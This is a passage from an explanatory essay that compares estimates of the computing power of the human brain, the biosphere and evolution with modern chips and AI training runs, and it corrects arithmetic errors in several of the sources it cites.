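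The communication method starts from the idea that moving information is often harder for a computer than doing arithmetic on it. It measures performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network of data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, at most about ten times the performance of supercomputers at the time. In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its performance would be equivalent to about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

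This estimate isn't really independent support for a high figure, because it uses the synapse count again with a different number of FLOP per spike. AI Impacts also estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 per second. Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.18 × 10^14, and multiplying the two high ends gives 6.4 × 10^14, exactly the range in TEPS. The conversion uses nearly 600 FLOP per traversed edge, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100, and this ratio depends on how engineers happened to balance the processors and wiring of a few supercomputers. Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage further work on it.

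### Where the estimates leave us

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he gives a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain, since neuroscientists have no consensus, he is not one himself, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. The publisher now warns that some of the content may be out of date.

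Much of the disagreement seems to come from different default assumptions. Until shown otherwise, some experts assume that the simple models that have worked so far will keep working, while others assume that the brain's chemistry matters. Existing evidence isn't strong enough to rule out either assumption. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Lack of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

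Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation shows how high estimates from the second starting point can go. Emulation means copying a particular brain's workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original, so the computing power required depends on how detailed the copy must be. Their estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, rise from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for the brain's metabolism and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. At a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, though people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

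These are very rough numbers. Carlsmith notes that the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the same chart, which would give 10^19 (10^15 components × 10 FLOP × 1,000 time steps per second). Kurzweil also gets 10^19, as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality, by allowing 1,000 calculations for each of 10^16 synaptic events per second.

The figure for metabolism is more than a thousand times the number of bits the brain could erase on 20 watts. An emulation at that level would spend nearly all its computation tracking chemistry rather than reproducing anything the brain could compute in the ordinary way, by erasing bits. A faithful copy may require this when nobody knows which details matter, but the figure is far too high as a threshold for machines in general.

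For comparisons with the world's computers, 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable central estimate for one brain, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. Someone who finds the results on dendrites persuasive would extend the upper end to about 10^21.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

A computer needs enough memory as well as enough speed to match a brain. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. An H100 matches the central estimate of a whole brain's FLOP/s but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing even the lower figure would take more than 700 of them. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, storing all the synaptic strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step.

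Bandwidth, the speed at which data can move between memory and processor, is another constraint. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses every second, a computer that keeps the synaptic strengths in a separate memory has to fetch about 60 terabytes per second just to look them up. The brain avoids this because each synapse stores its strength where it is used. Carlsmith has the impression that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

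An ordinary image classifier learns first and is then frozen, and the learning takes far more computation than the classifying. One well-known network uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train. People learn while they work, and nobody knows how the brain does this. A machine that matched people at every task would also have to learn while working.

Defenders of FLOP/s have a fair answer to each of these points. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth. It must still do the arithmetic, so the FLOP/s requirement holds whatever its other requirements are. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, was already aware of the objection and rates both machines and brains by memory as well as speed.

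Learning continuously may not take much more computation than running the system. In the method that trains most artificial networks, each learning step is a backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so learning roughly doubles the total. Several experts told Carlsmith that they would allow between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which stays within his range. Training takes so much computation because the steps are repeated many times, and a brain spreads its repetitions over many years. But under some of the more elaborate theories, in which every synapse has several variables so that new memories don't erase old ones, the computation needed could increase up to thirtyfold, and Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

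### Eight billion brains

With a world population of about eight billion, the all-brains threshold is

8 × 10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s,

or one H100 for every person alive. The table shows how the result changes with the estimate for a single brain.

| Basis of the estimate | One brain (operations per second) | All brains |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 |
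| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10^14 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, central judgment | 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Kurzweil, synapse count | 2 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^31 |

Population size adds almost no uncertainty. Using Kurzweil's round figure of 10 billion people would raise the threshold by only a quarter, while the estimate for a single brain is uncertain by four orders of magnitude.

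It is less clear that the sum means anything, because adding up the rates treats humanity as one computer, and its parts are poorly connected. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that various human motor outputs carry about 10 to 40 bits per second. Speaking and typing are motor outputs, so this is roughly how fast one person can communicate with another. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 25 to 100 trillion operations for each bit it outputs. No crowd could run a weather simulation in their heads, however large their combined capacity, because each part of the calculation constantly needs results from neighbouring parts.

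People's thinking is still useful when they communicate slowly, because some problems take an immense amount of work but have a very short answer. Carlsmith mentions a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to factor into two primes. A person could dictate one of those primes in well under a minute. In much of science, too, one person's years of thought reach everyone else as a few pages. So the sum is a fair measure of how much people can do separately, but a poor measure of how much they could do together on a single problem.

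Even as a measure of separate work, the total for all human brains counts a lot of repetition, since every brain does its own seeing, walking and understanding of speech. The machine total has the same problems. The world's computers mostly work on separate tasks, many of them identical, and the links between them are much slower than the connections inside each one. Comparing the two totals is therefore reasonable as long as both are treated as measures of capacity scattered over many places.

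The comparison fails when the machines are closely connected. A cluster of 8,000 H100s performs about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At the central figure for one brain, that equals 8,000 people, or a millionth of the all-brains threshold. But the chips can share intermediate results billions of times faster than those people could talk. On a problem that needs constant exchange, the cluster could therefore outperform any number of brains, even while the total computing power of all machines was far below the threshold.

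## Estimating what the biosphere processes per second

Estimates of the biosphere's processing rate are based on counting events, rather than on the computing power needed to reproduce its functions, and range from about 3 × 10^29 to 10^41 events per second. They differ partly because some authors count copied letters of DNA and others count chemical bonds. The two highest figures would require far more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun.

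### Transcribing all the DNA at once

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, combined surveys of living matter with typical genome sizes and arrived at 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, in all living things. To get a rate from this total, they considered transcription, in which an enzyme called RNA polymerase travels along a stretch of DNA and builds a matching strand of RNA. Copying one letter is a *nucleotide operation*, and the number per second is abbreviated NOPS. Biologists have measured polymerases moving at 18 to 42 bases per second, so the paper uses 30:

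5.3 × 10^37 × 30 ≈ 1.6 × 10^39 nucleotide operations per second.

Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, ran at about 10^17 FLOP/s. On these figures the biosphere had 10^22 times its processing power.

The multiplication is wrong because thirty bases per second is the speed of one polymerase, and applying it to every base assumes that each base in the world has its own polymerase. Cells would then transcribe their entire genomes thirty times each second. That many polymerases wouldn't fit, since each one covers a few dozen bases. A single polymerase at that speed would need about 30 hours to transcribe an average bacterial genome of 3.2 million base pairs.

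Landenmark and colleagues call their figure a potential rate and acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is being transcribed at any moment. In active *E. coli* at 37°C, about 25 percent of genes are being transcribed, and the researchers expect the share to be much lower in nature. Multiplying the potential rate by the share of active genes would still give too high an estimate, because a gene of 1,000 bases with one polymerase on it counts as active but contributes only 30 operations per second, not 30,000.

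A sounder method is to count the enzymes:

rate = cells × working polymerases per cell × bases per second.

A well-fed *E. coli* has a few thousand RNA polymerases, many of them idle at any moment, so 1,000 active polymerases is a reasonable round estimate for a busy bacterium. For the much larger cells of plants and animals, 100,000 is a generous guess. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that there are 5 × 10^30 cells of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, which have no cell nucleus) and about 2.5 × 10^28 cells of plants and animals. At 30 bases per second per polymerase, the prokaryotes would perform 1.5 × 10^35 operations per second, and the plants and animals about 7 × 10^34. The total, roughly 2 × 10^35, is about 7,000 times lower than the original figure, and it still assumes that every cell on Earth is about as active as a well-fed bacterium in a laboratory culture.

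Later authors disagree about the original figure because the paper's abstract gives only a lower bound of 10^24 NOPS for the biosphere. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) quotes that number in a discussion of the computing power behind evolution, and Kempes and colleagues also use it. Scharf and Witkowski cite the same paper for 10^39, which is fifteen orders of magnitude higher.

### Checking the sum against the energy supply

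Scharf and Witkowski tested the higher figure by asking how much power it would take. They allowed about 10^-19 joules for each operation, roughly what a cell spends on adding one amino acid to a protein:

10^39 operations per second × 10^-19 joules = 10^20 watts.

That is about a thousand times the sunlight the Earth's surface absorbs. It is also a million times the biosphere's power budget, based on an earlier estimate of about 100 terawatts (10^14 watts).

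The result doesn't depend much on the assumed energy per operation. Kurian says that RNA polymerase gives off about 10 *kT* of heat per base, or 4 × 10^-20 joules. Even if each operation used that little energy, 10^39 operations per second would need 400 times the absorbed sunlight.

More efficient cells could not close the gap either. *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution* (2016) points out that the usable energy in sunlight limits the biosphere's rate of computation, however one describes its states. Kempes and colleagues estimate that selecting one DNA letter from a mixture of four takes at least 5.74 × 10^-21 joules. If life could use all 10^17 watts of absorbed sunlight for such selections at this minimum energy, it would make about 1.7 × 10^37 of them per second, or one percent of the rate Landenmark and colleagues calculated.

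The estimate based on counting polymerases also implies more power than the biosphere has, though by a smaller factor. At 10^-19 joules each, 2 × 10^35 operations per second would need 2 × 10^16 watts, 200 times the biosphere's budget. Most polymerases must therefore be idle most of the time.

Scharf and Witkowski estimated a realistic rate from the power available to a single cell. Where energy is scarce, a typical microbe lives on between 1.5 × 10^-20 and 2.2 × 10^-18 watts, depending on its type. Transcribing every base of its genome at once would take about 10^-11 watts. The real rate can therefore be only about 10^-9 to 10^-7 of the maximum, even if transcription uses most of the cell's energy, as it does in some species. Applying those fractions to 10^39 brings the world total below 10^30 to 10^32 per second.

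Their check on this result contains a small error. They say the corrected rates would use less than about 100 gigawatts to 1 terawatt, but 10^32 operations per second at 10^-19 joules each would use 10 terawatts, which is still within the biosphere's power budget.

Divided among 5 × 10^30 cells, the corrected range is 0.2 to 20 transcribed bases per second per cell. Since one polymerase transcribes 30 bases per second, the average cell would have less than one polymerase at work. The average could be this low because a large share of the Earth's living matter barely grows.

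Still, the correction may go too far. It applies the power use of energy-starved microbes to the whole biosphere, but 100 terawatts divided by the number of cells is 2 × 10^-17 watts per cell, nine times the top of the range it uses. It also treats prokaryotes as holding most of the DNA, whereas Landenmark and colleagues assign about two thirds to plants. If all 100 terawatts went into transcription at 10^-19 joules per base, the rate would be 10^33 bases per second. The true rate must be lower, and probably much lower.

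### Counting what cells copy and build

Kempes and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from how fast cells grow. A bacterium copies its genome once per division, so its rate of nucleotide operations is its genome size multiplied by its division rate. For all the bacteria on Earth, this gives 2.54 × 10^29 nucleotide operations per second. That rate is enough to copy all the bacterial DNA in Landenmark and colleagues' estimate about once every two years, which seems plausible for a population that includes many nearly dormant cells.

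The estimate for translation, the building of proteins, starts with how many ribosomes a bacterium needs. Before the bacterium divides, its ribosomes must make a second set of all its proteins, including the ribosomes' own, and replace any that break down. Each ribosome reads up to 63 bases of RNA per second, and three bases specify one amino acid, so it adds at most 21 amino acids per second. Based on the slowest-growing bacteria known, the estimated world total is 1.86 × 10^30 amino-acid operations per second.

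This figure is deliberately low. It equals about one amino acid every three seconds for each bacterium, far below what a single ribosome could do. Adding an amino acid actually takes 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, so the total would use about 0.6 terawatts, or less than one percent of the biosphere's power budget. The figure could be higher, but even using the entire budget for translation would support only about 3 × 10^32 operations per second.

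The total could vary by many orders of magnitude depending on the average size and growth rate of the bacteria. Larger bacteria grow faster and need more ribosomes, until they reach what Kempes and colleagues call the "ribosome catastrophe", when a cell can no longer hold as many ribosomes as its growth requires. Part of this sensitivity arises because the number of cells is held fixed, so larger cells mean more living matter. The rate per gram stays within about a factor of ten across most bacterial sizes. Growth rate is the more serious problem, because nobody knows how fast most microbes in nature grow.

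The calculation also leaves out plants, animals and fungi. The biomass census that Kurian uses puts plants at about 450 billion tonnes of carbon and bacteria at about 70 billion. Kempes and colleagues found that a mammalian cell translates at about the same rate per gram as an average bacterium. If the same were true of plants, including them would raise the total roughly sevenfold, but much of a tree is dead wood that makes no protein.

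Gregory Laughlin had already reached a similar number by a much shorter route. In Nautilus, he assumed that living things produce 10^18 grams of new wet biomass a year and that a cell weighs a billionth of a gram, which means 10^27 new cells a year. Each division copies about a billion base pairs, and he counts ten bit operations for each:

10^27 cells × 10^9 base pairs × 10 bit operations ≈ 10^37 bit operations per year.

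Dividing by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 3 × 10^29 per second.

Kempes and colleagues say that their figure agrees well with Laughlin's, but theirs is in nucleotides and his is in bit operations. He assumed ten bit operations per base, which is hard to justify because choosing one letter from four needs only two bits. Without that multiplier, his rate is 3 × 10^28 nucleotides per second, about an eighth of theirs. That is surprisingly close to their more careful estimate for a calculation made from rules of thumb. He also assumed 10^18 base pairs per gram of living matter, while the totals in Landenmark and colleagues imply about 25 times as many.

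### How efficiently cells do it

A cell's individual operations use close to the minimum energy that physics allows. Copying DNA is less efficient than translation because the cell uses 12 ATP molecules, or 9.5 × 10^-19 joules, for each letter. Kempes and colleagues estimate that this is 165 times the minimum, compared with 26 times for translation.

Both ratios depend on how one calculates the minimum. The usual calculation starts with a well-mixed supply of building blocks and finds the least energy needed to arrange them in one particular order. Treating molecules of the same kind as distinguishable raises the minimum by a factor of 1.6 for proteins and about ten for DNA, so the cell uses around 16 times the minimum in both cases. Neither calculation includes the energy needed to gather scattered molecules into a line, so the true ratios are probably lower still.

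A whole cell is less efficient than its ribosomes because some of the proteins the ribosomes build only replace damaged ones. In the smallest bacteria, most translation goes to these replacements, and a protein that contributes to growth takes more than ten times as much energy per amino acid as it does in the largest bacteria. In yeast and mammalian cells, the energy used per amino acid is close to what the ribosome alone uses.

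Kempes and colleagues compare this with supercomputers, which they say used about 5.27 × 10^-13 joules per bit operation, or 1.7 million times as much as a ribosome uses to add an amino acid. That ratio is somewhat uncertain because Tianhe-2 used about 5.3 × 10^-10 joules per FLOP, a thousand times their figure. They seem either to have assumed 1,000 bit operations per FLOP or to have made a unit error.

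The biosphere's advantage also disappears when the comparison includes all the energy that reaches the planet. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so at Laughlin's rate the biosphere performs about 2 × 10^12 bit operations per joule. In 2021, Centauri Dreams reported his team's finding that this was ten times better than artificial computing. But an H100 performs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule of electricity, and Laughlin now counts each FLOP as 100 bit operations. By that count, the chip performs about 100 times as many bit operations per joule as the biosphere.

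This comparison isn't quite fair, because people first have to generate the chip's electricity, while most of the sunlight only warms the ground or evaporates water. A ribosome is far more efficient than a chip at a single step, but the biosphere uses very little of its energy to copy DNA.

### Counting chemical bonds

Lloyd and Reilly get a much higher total because their bio-ops cover all of life's chemistry. The Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts from the Sun, and they estimate that 10^16 to 10^17 watts are available to living things after air, ground and water reflect or absorb the rest. Photosynthesis captures 1 to 3 percent of that, which they round to 10^14 to 10^15 watts. Heat from the Earth's interior adds little, since it totals only about 5 × 10^13 watts.

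They then divide by the energy of a bond. Covalent bonds, which hold molecules together, have energies of 1 to 3 electronvolts. Hydrogen bonds, which among other things join the two strands of DNA, are about ten times weaker. At the two ends of the range this gives

10^14 watts / (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) ≈ 6 × 10^32 per second

for 1 electronvolt per operation, and

10^15 watts / (1.6 × 10^-20 joules) ≈ 6 × 10^34 per second

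for 0.1 electronvolts. Lloyd and Reilly round these to 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second.

The method starts from the energy supply, so its estimate can't exceed what that supply allows, and it covers plants, animals and microbes. But the upper end of the estimate looks too high. If the biosphere runs on about 100 terawatts, as Scharf and Witkowski assume, the power is at the bottom of the range and the rate is between about 6 × 10^32 and 6 × 10^33.

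A more basic difficulty is that dividing power by bond energy gives the number of events per second only if each bond's worth of energy drives exactly one event. When one hydrogen bond breaks and another forms, the second releases about as much energy as the first absorbed, so the same energy can drive many such events and the estimate can be too low. It can also be too high, because a plant may store captured energy in wood or lose it as heat without any useful chemical change. The result is a reasonable guide to the scale of life's chemistry, though nobody has counted the reactions.

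This estimate differs from that of Kempes and colleagues mostly because the two count different things, so both can be roughly right. Kempes and colleagues count translation, which at their rate uses well under one percent of the biosphere's power. Lloyd and Reilly also count the processes that use the rest.

One of the same paper's figures for computers is wrong by a wide margin. Lloyd and Reilly say that data centres in the United States consume about half a terawatt, ten times what the country's inhabitants consume as food. That is five times their own figure for all the world's computers, 10^11 watts.

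The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report cited for the half terawatt gives a far lower figure. It estimates that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts. Food supplied the country's roughly 340 million people with about 100 watts each, or 34 gigawatts in total, which is more than the data centres used. The report's highest projection for 2028, 580 terawatt-hours, would average 66 gigawatts. Perhaps the half terawatt comes from mistaking a yearly total in terawatt-hours for a power in terawatts. The error doesn't affect the estimate for the biosphere, but it exaggerates how much energy computers waste compared with living things.

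### Ultraviolet light in protein fibres

Kurian calculates a rate a million times higher than the top of that range. His argument relies on *superradiance*, a quantum effect in which many molecules share the energy of one photon, or particle of light, and release it together. If *n* molecules share a photon, they can emit it up to *n* times faster than one molecule could. The protein fibres that give cells their shape contain large, orderly networks of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Kurian and his colleagues found signs of superradiance in these fibres at room temperature.

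These fast emissions are the basis of his 10^13 operations per second for each fibre. To extend that rate to the whole planet, he takes the 465 billion tonnes of carbon in eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and assumes a billionth of a gram of carbon per cell and 100 fibres per cell:

4.65 × 10^26 cells × 100 fibres × 10^13 per second ≈ 5 × 10^41 operations per second.

He reports this as about 10^41. He calculates about 10^25 operations per second for the neurons of all animals, so almost all of the higher figure comes from the proposed computing inside cells, most of them in plants.

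Even if cells did compute this way, the energy required would make the number hard to accept as a description of what life does now. An ultraviolet photon of the kind he describes carries 4.4 electronvolts, or 7 × 10^-19 joules. If every operation used one photon, 10^41 operations per second would need 7 × 10^22 watts, about 400,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Only a small part of that sunlight is ultraviolet, and he suggests that the photons inside living things come from the extremely weak light that metabolism gives off.

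Kurian's own figures raise the same problem. He calculates that a human brain running at the full superradiant rate would have to dissipate up to 10^5 watts to correct its errors, 5,000 times the power a brain uses. He considers this physically sustainable because the total over 30 years would be only 0.1 percent of the energy equivalent of the brain's mass. But a brain gets its energy from food and cannot convert its mass into energy.

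Lloyd's first public reaction was favourable, with the science journalist Tibi Puiu quoting him as saying that it was good to be reminded how much more powerful life's computing is than that of machines. But when Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify the numbers, their estimate of the present rate was six to eight orders of magnitude below Kurian's. They agree with him that life is far ahead of machines, but they use a different method. Kurian multiplies the number of fibres by their greatest possible speed, while Lloyd and Reilly divide the energy that living things actually capture by the energy each operation requires. Their approach is much more credible for estimating the rate at which life processes information today.

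Lloyd and Reilly also misdescribe part of Kurian's argument. They say that his upper figure for life's whole history assumes that organisms devote all their mass-energy to computing, and they attribute his lower figure to superradiance. In Kurian's paper, the upper figure comes from superradiance, and the lower one is an older estimate based on neurons. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether light emission in protein fibres counts as computing, which Lloyd and Reilly don't address.

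### The lead over machines

The best-known ratio of biosphere to machine computation uses Laughlin's rate for copying DNA. Centauri Dreams reports that Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues found in a working paper that the biosphere does about 10^6 times as much computation as machines. With the biosphere at 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second, this implies a total of about 3 × 10^23 for machines.

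Laughlin's article in Nautilus and *Bit operations*, a blog post he wrote after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, both imply a different ratio, with the biosphere ahead of machines by a factor of about 30 million. The blog post estimates that machines perform about 10^22 bit operations per second. That is below the total implied by the working paper two years earlier, although the world's computing had grown since then. Some of the change in his ratio must therefore come from revised estimates of machine computing, so the ratios are not a record of machines catching up.

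In a later post, *the singularity* (2025), he rated all the world's computing as equivalent to 30 million H100s, each running at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, with 100 bit operations per FLOP:

3 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^15 × 100 = 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second.

This reduces the biosphere's lead to a factor of 50,000. Counting each copied base as ten bit operations and each FLOP as 100 makes the lead ten times smaller than it would be if copied bases were compared directly with FLOP, which would give a factor of 500,000.

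The most useful figures for comparison with machines are about 10^30 operations per second for copying DNA and building proteins, and 10^33 to 10^35 for all of life's chemistry. The first figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way, and the lower end of the second range is more likely. The table lists the estimates and their main weaknesses.

| Operations per second | Unit | Method | Main weakness |
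|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^39 | Nucleotides transcribed | Landenmark and colleagues: all DNA × speed of one polymerase | Puts a polymerase on every base |
| About 2 × 10^35 | Nucleotides transcribed | Cells × working polymerases × speed | Treats every cell as highly active; enzyme numbers are rough guesses |
| Below 10^30 to 10^32 | Nucleotides transcribed | Scharf and Witkowski: power per cell / energy per operation | Applies the power use of starved microbes to all life |
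| 2.5 × 10^29 | Nucleotides copied | Kempes and colleagues: genome size × division rate | Bacteria only; growth rates in nature poorly known |
| 1.9 × 10^30 | Amino acids added | Kempes and colleagues: ribosomes × speed | Bacteria only; assumes the slowest known growth |
| 3 × 10^29 | Bit operations in copying DNA | Laughlin in Nautilus: new cells per year × DNA per cell | Unexplained factor of ten per base |
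| 10^33 to 10^35 | Bio-ops | Lloyd and Reilly: photosynthetic power / bond energy | Assumes each joule pays for one event |
| 10^41 | Superradiant emissions | Kurian: protein fibres × maximum speed | No evidence that cells compute this way; far exceeds the energy supply |

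## Estimating what evolution has processed in all

The rates in the previous section describe how much processing life does now. Some authors ask how much it took to produce human intelligence, because machines that could do as much might be able to repeat the search. Engineers would run a *genetic algorithm*, a program that makes many variants of a design, tests them, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. With enough computing power, this might produce human-level intelligence without anyone understanding how it works. If so, hardware alone would be enough, whereas nobody claims that hardware matching the biosphere's current rate would be enough by itself.

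Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this argument and find two premises that need defending. One is that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. The other is that computers will soon be fast enough to do the same amount of searching in a reasonable time.

### Every neuron for a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than organisms to check the premise about speed. Most living things are bacteria, but engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Testing candidates usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing an animal's intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops and learns.

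The estimate starts with 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because many small insects have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Simulating a billion years in one year means running everything a billion times faster than life:

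10^25 neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s.

The most detailed models Shulman and Bostrom consider take about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which raises the estimate to 10^44 FLOP/s. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but the low end doesn't follow from their inputs, which give 10^34 even at 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

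These rates assume that the simulation has to finish in a year, and a ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed. Multiplying them by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total work, 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. With the low end corrected, the total is at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom say a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. At the pace they use, tenfold every 6.7 years, speeds would reach 10^31 FLOP/s in a century, which is just the bottom of their published range. Reaching the corrected figure would take about 120 years.

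### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020) made a similar calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The evolution anchor is the largest of the six and has three factors.

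- **Time.** Animals separated from other complex life about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
- **Number of animals.** She assumes 10^21 alive at any moment, based on nematodes, tiny worms whose population is somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22.
- **Computation per animal.** She allows 10^4 FLOP/s. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so this is roughly one FLOP per synapse per second, in line with Carlsmith's central estimate for people.

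Multiplying them gives

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

The estimate is based on nematodes because the number of animals with very small nervous systems has probably stayed about the same throughout the period, while the human population was tiny for almost all of it. Cotra notes that today's roughly seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, add up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes.

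With 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives a total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's. Her total is lower because her nematodes, with about 300 neurons each, have a thirtieth as many neurons altogether as Shulman and Bostrom's animals, she allows about a thirtieth as much computation per neuron, and her period is a third as long. Adding their insects to her worms, at her rate of computation per neuron, would raise her total only about fourfold. The rate assumed per neuron matters more, because it varies by ten orders of magnitude across the models that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

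Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent and puts another 10 percent on the possibility that even more computation is needed. So she uses 10^41 FLOP mainly as a cautious upper estimate.

### Counting DNA and chemistry as well

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software*, Roman Yampolskiy asks why nobody has used a genetic algorithm to produce a substantial program from scratch, given that these algorithms imitate evolution. He thinks lack of computing power is a very likely explanation, and cites Landenmark and colleagues' transcription rate, but doesn't calculate a total from it. Over four billion years, that rate would give 2 × 10^56 operations, which is far too high because the rate itself is far too high.

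He also quotes a more careful estimate by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. About 10^31 cells with 10^6 base pairs each, dividing every 10^6 seconds (about 12 days), copy 10^31 base pairs per second. Over three billion years, this comes to 10^48 copying operations. Mahoney raises the total to about 10^50 to include transcription and protein synthesis.

Mahoney puts the world's computing at about 10^20 operations per second, growing tenfold every five years, and expects it to be powerful enough by about 2080. He appears to confuse a rate with a total. At that pace, computing would reach roughly 10^32 to 10^33 operations per second in 2080, which is about the rate at which the cells in his estimate work. Repeating all 10^50 operations would still take billions of years. To finish in one year, the world's computers would need to run 3 × 10^42 operations per second. They would reach that speed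 around 2130.

Over four billion years, Lloyd and Reilly's rate for the biosphere also adds up to at least 10^50 bio-ops, and possibly as many as 10^52. This assumes that life was always as active as it is now, which is doubtful for the long period before plants spread over the land.

Lloyd and Reilly's total is nine to eleven orders of magnitude above Cotra's. About one of these comes from the longer period, since life is much older than nervous systems. The other eight to ten come from counting all of life's chemistry instead of only the signalling between neurons. A growing tree adds to their total but not to Cotra's. Cotra's total is more relevant to someone who wants to evolve a mind, unless the important discoveries came before neurons. Some may have, and Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that the way genomes are organised already makes evolution a better search.

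### Compared with the largest training runs

Training an AI system is also a search, so the computation it takes is a natural comparison for these totals. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate dates from September 2025 or earlier, since RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites it. Developers often keep these numbers secret, so newer models may have used more. Epoch's estimates also exclude experiments done before the final run, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains.

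The gap to Cotra's total is

log₂(10^41 / (5 × 10^26)) ≈ 48 doublings.

The table gives the same calculation for the other totals.

| Basis | Total operations | Doublings beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published low end | 3 × 10^38 | 39 |
| Cotra, nematodes | 10^41 | 48 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10^41 | 49 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron | 3 × 10^44 | 59 |
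| Mahoney, copying of DNA only | 10^48 | 71 |
| Lloyd and Reilly, low end | 10^50 | 77 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 82 |
| Lloyd and Reilly, high end | 10^52 | 84 |

Lloyd and Reilly's rows count molecular events, while Grok 4's figure is in FLOP. If we counted the chips' transistor switchings instead, at the earlier rate of 15,000 per FLOP, the gap would shrink by about 14 doublings. Lloyd and Reilly compare their 10^50 bio-ops with the 10^14 to 10^15 bits of text that language models learn from, which exaggerates the difference because it compares operations with stored data.

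Epoch finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or one doubling every five months. At that pace, 48 doublings would take about 20 years, but the pace is very unlikely to last that long. At the H100's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 5 × 10^28 joules, as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 9,000 years. Nobody could repeat evolution in this way without far more efficient chips or a search that needs much less computation.

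### Could engineers do it with much less?

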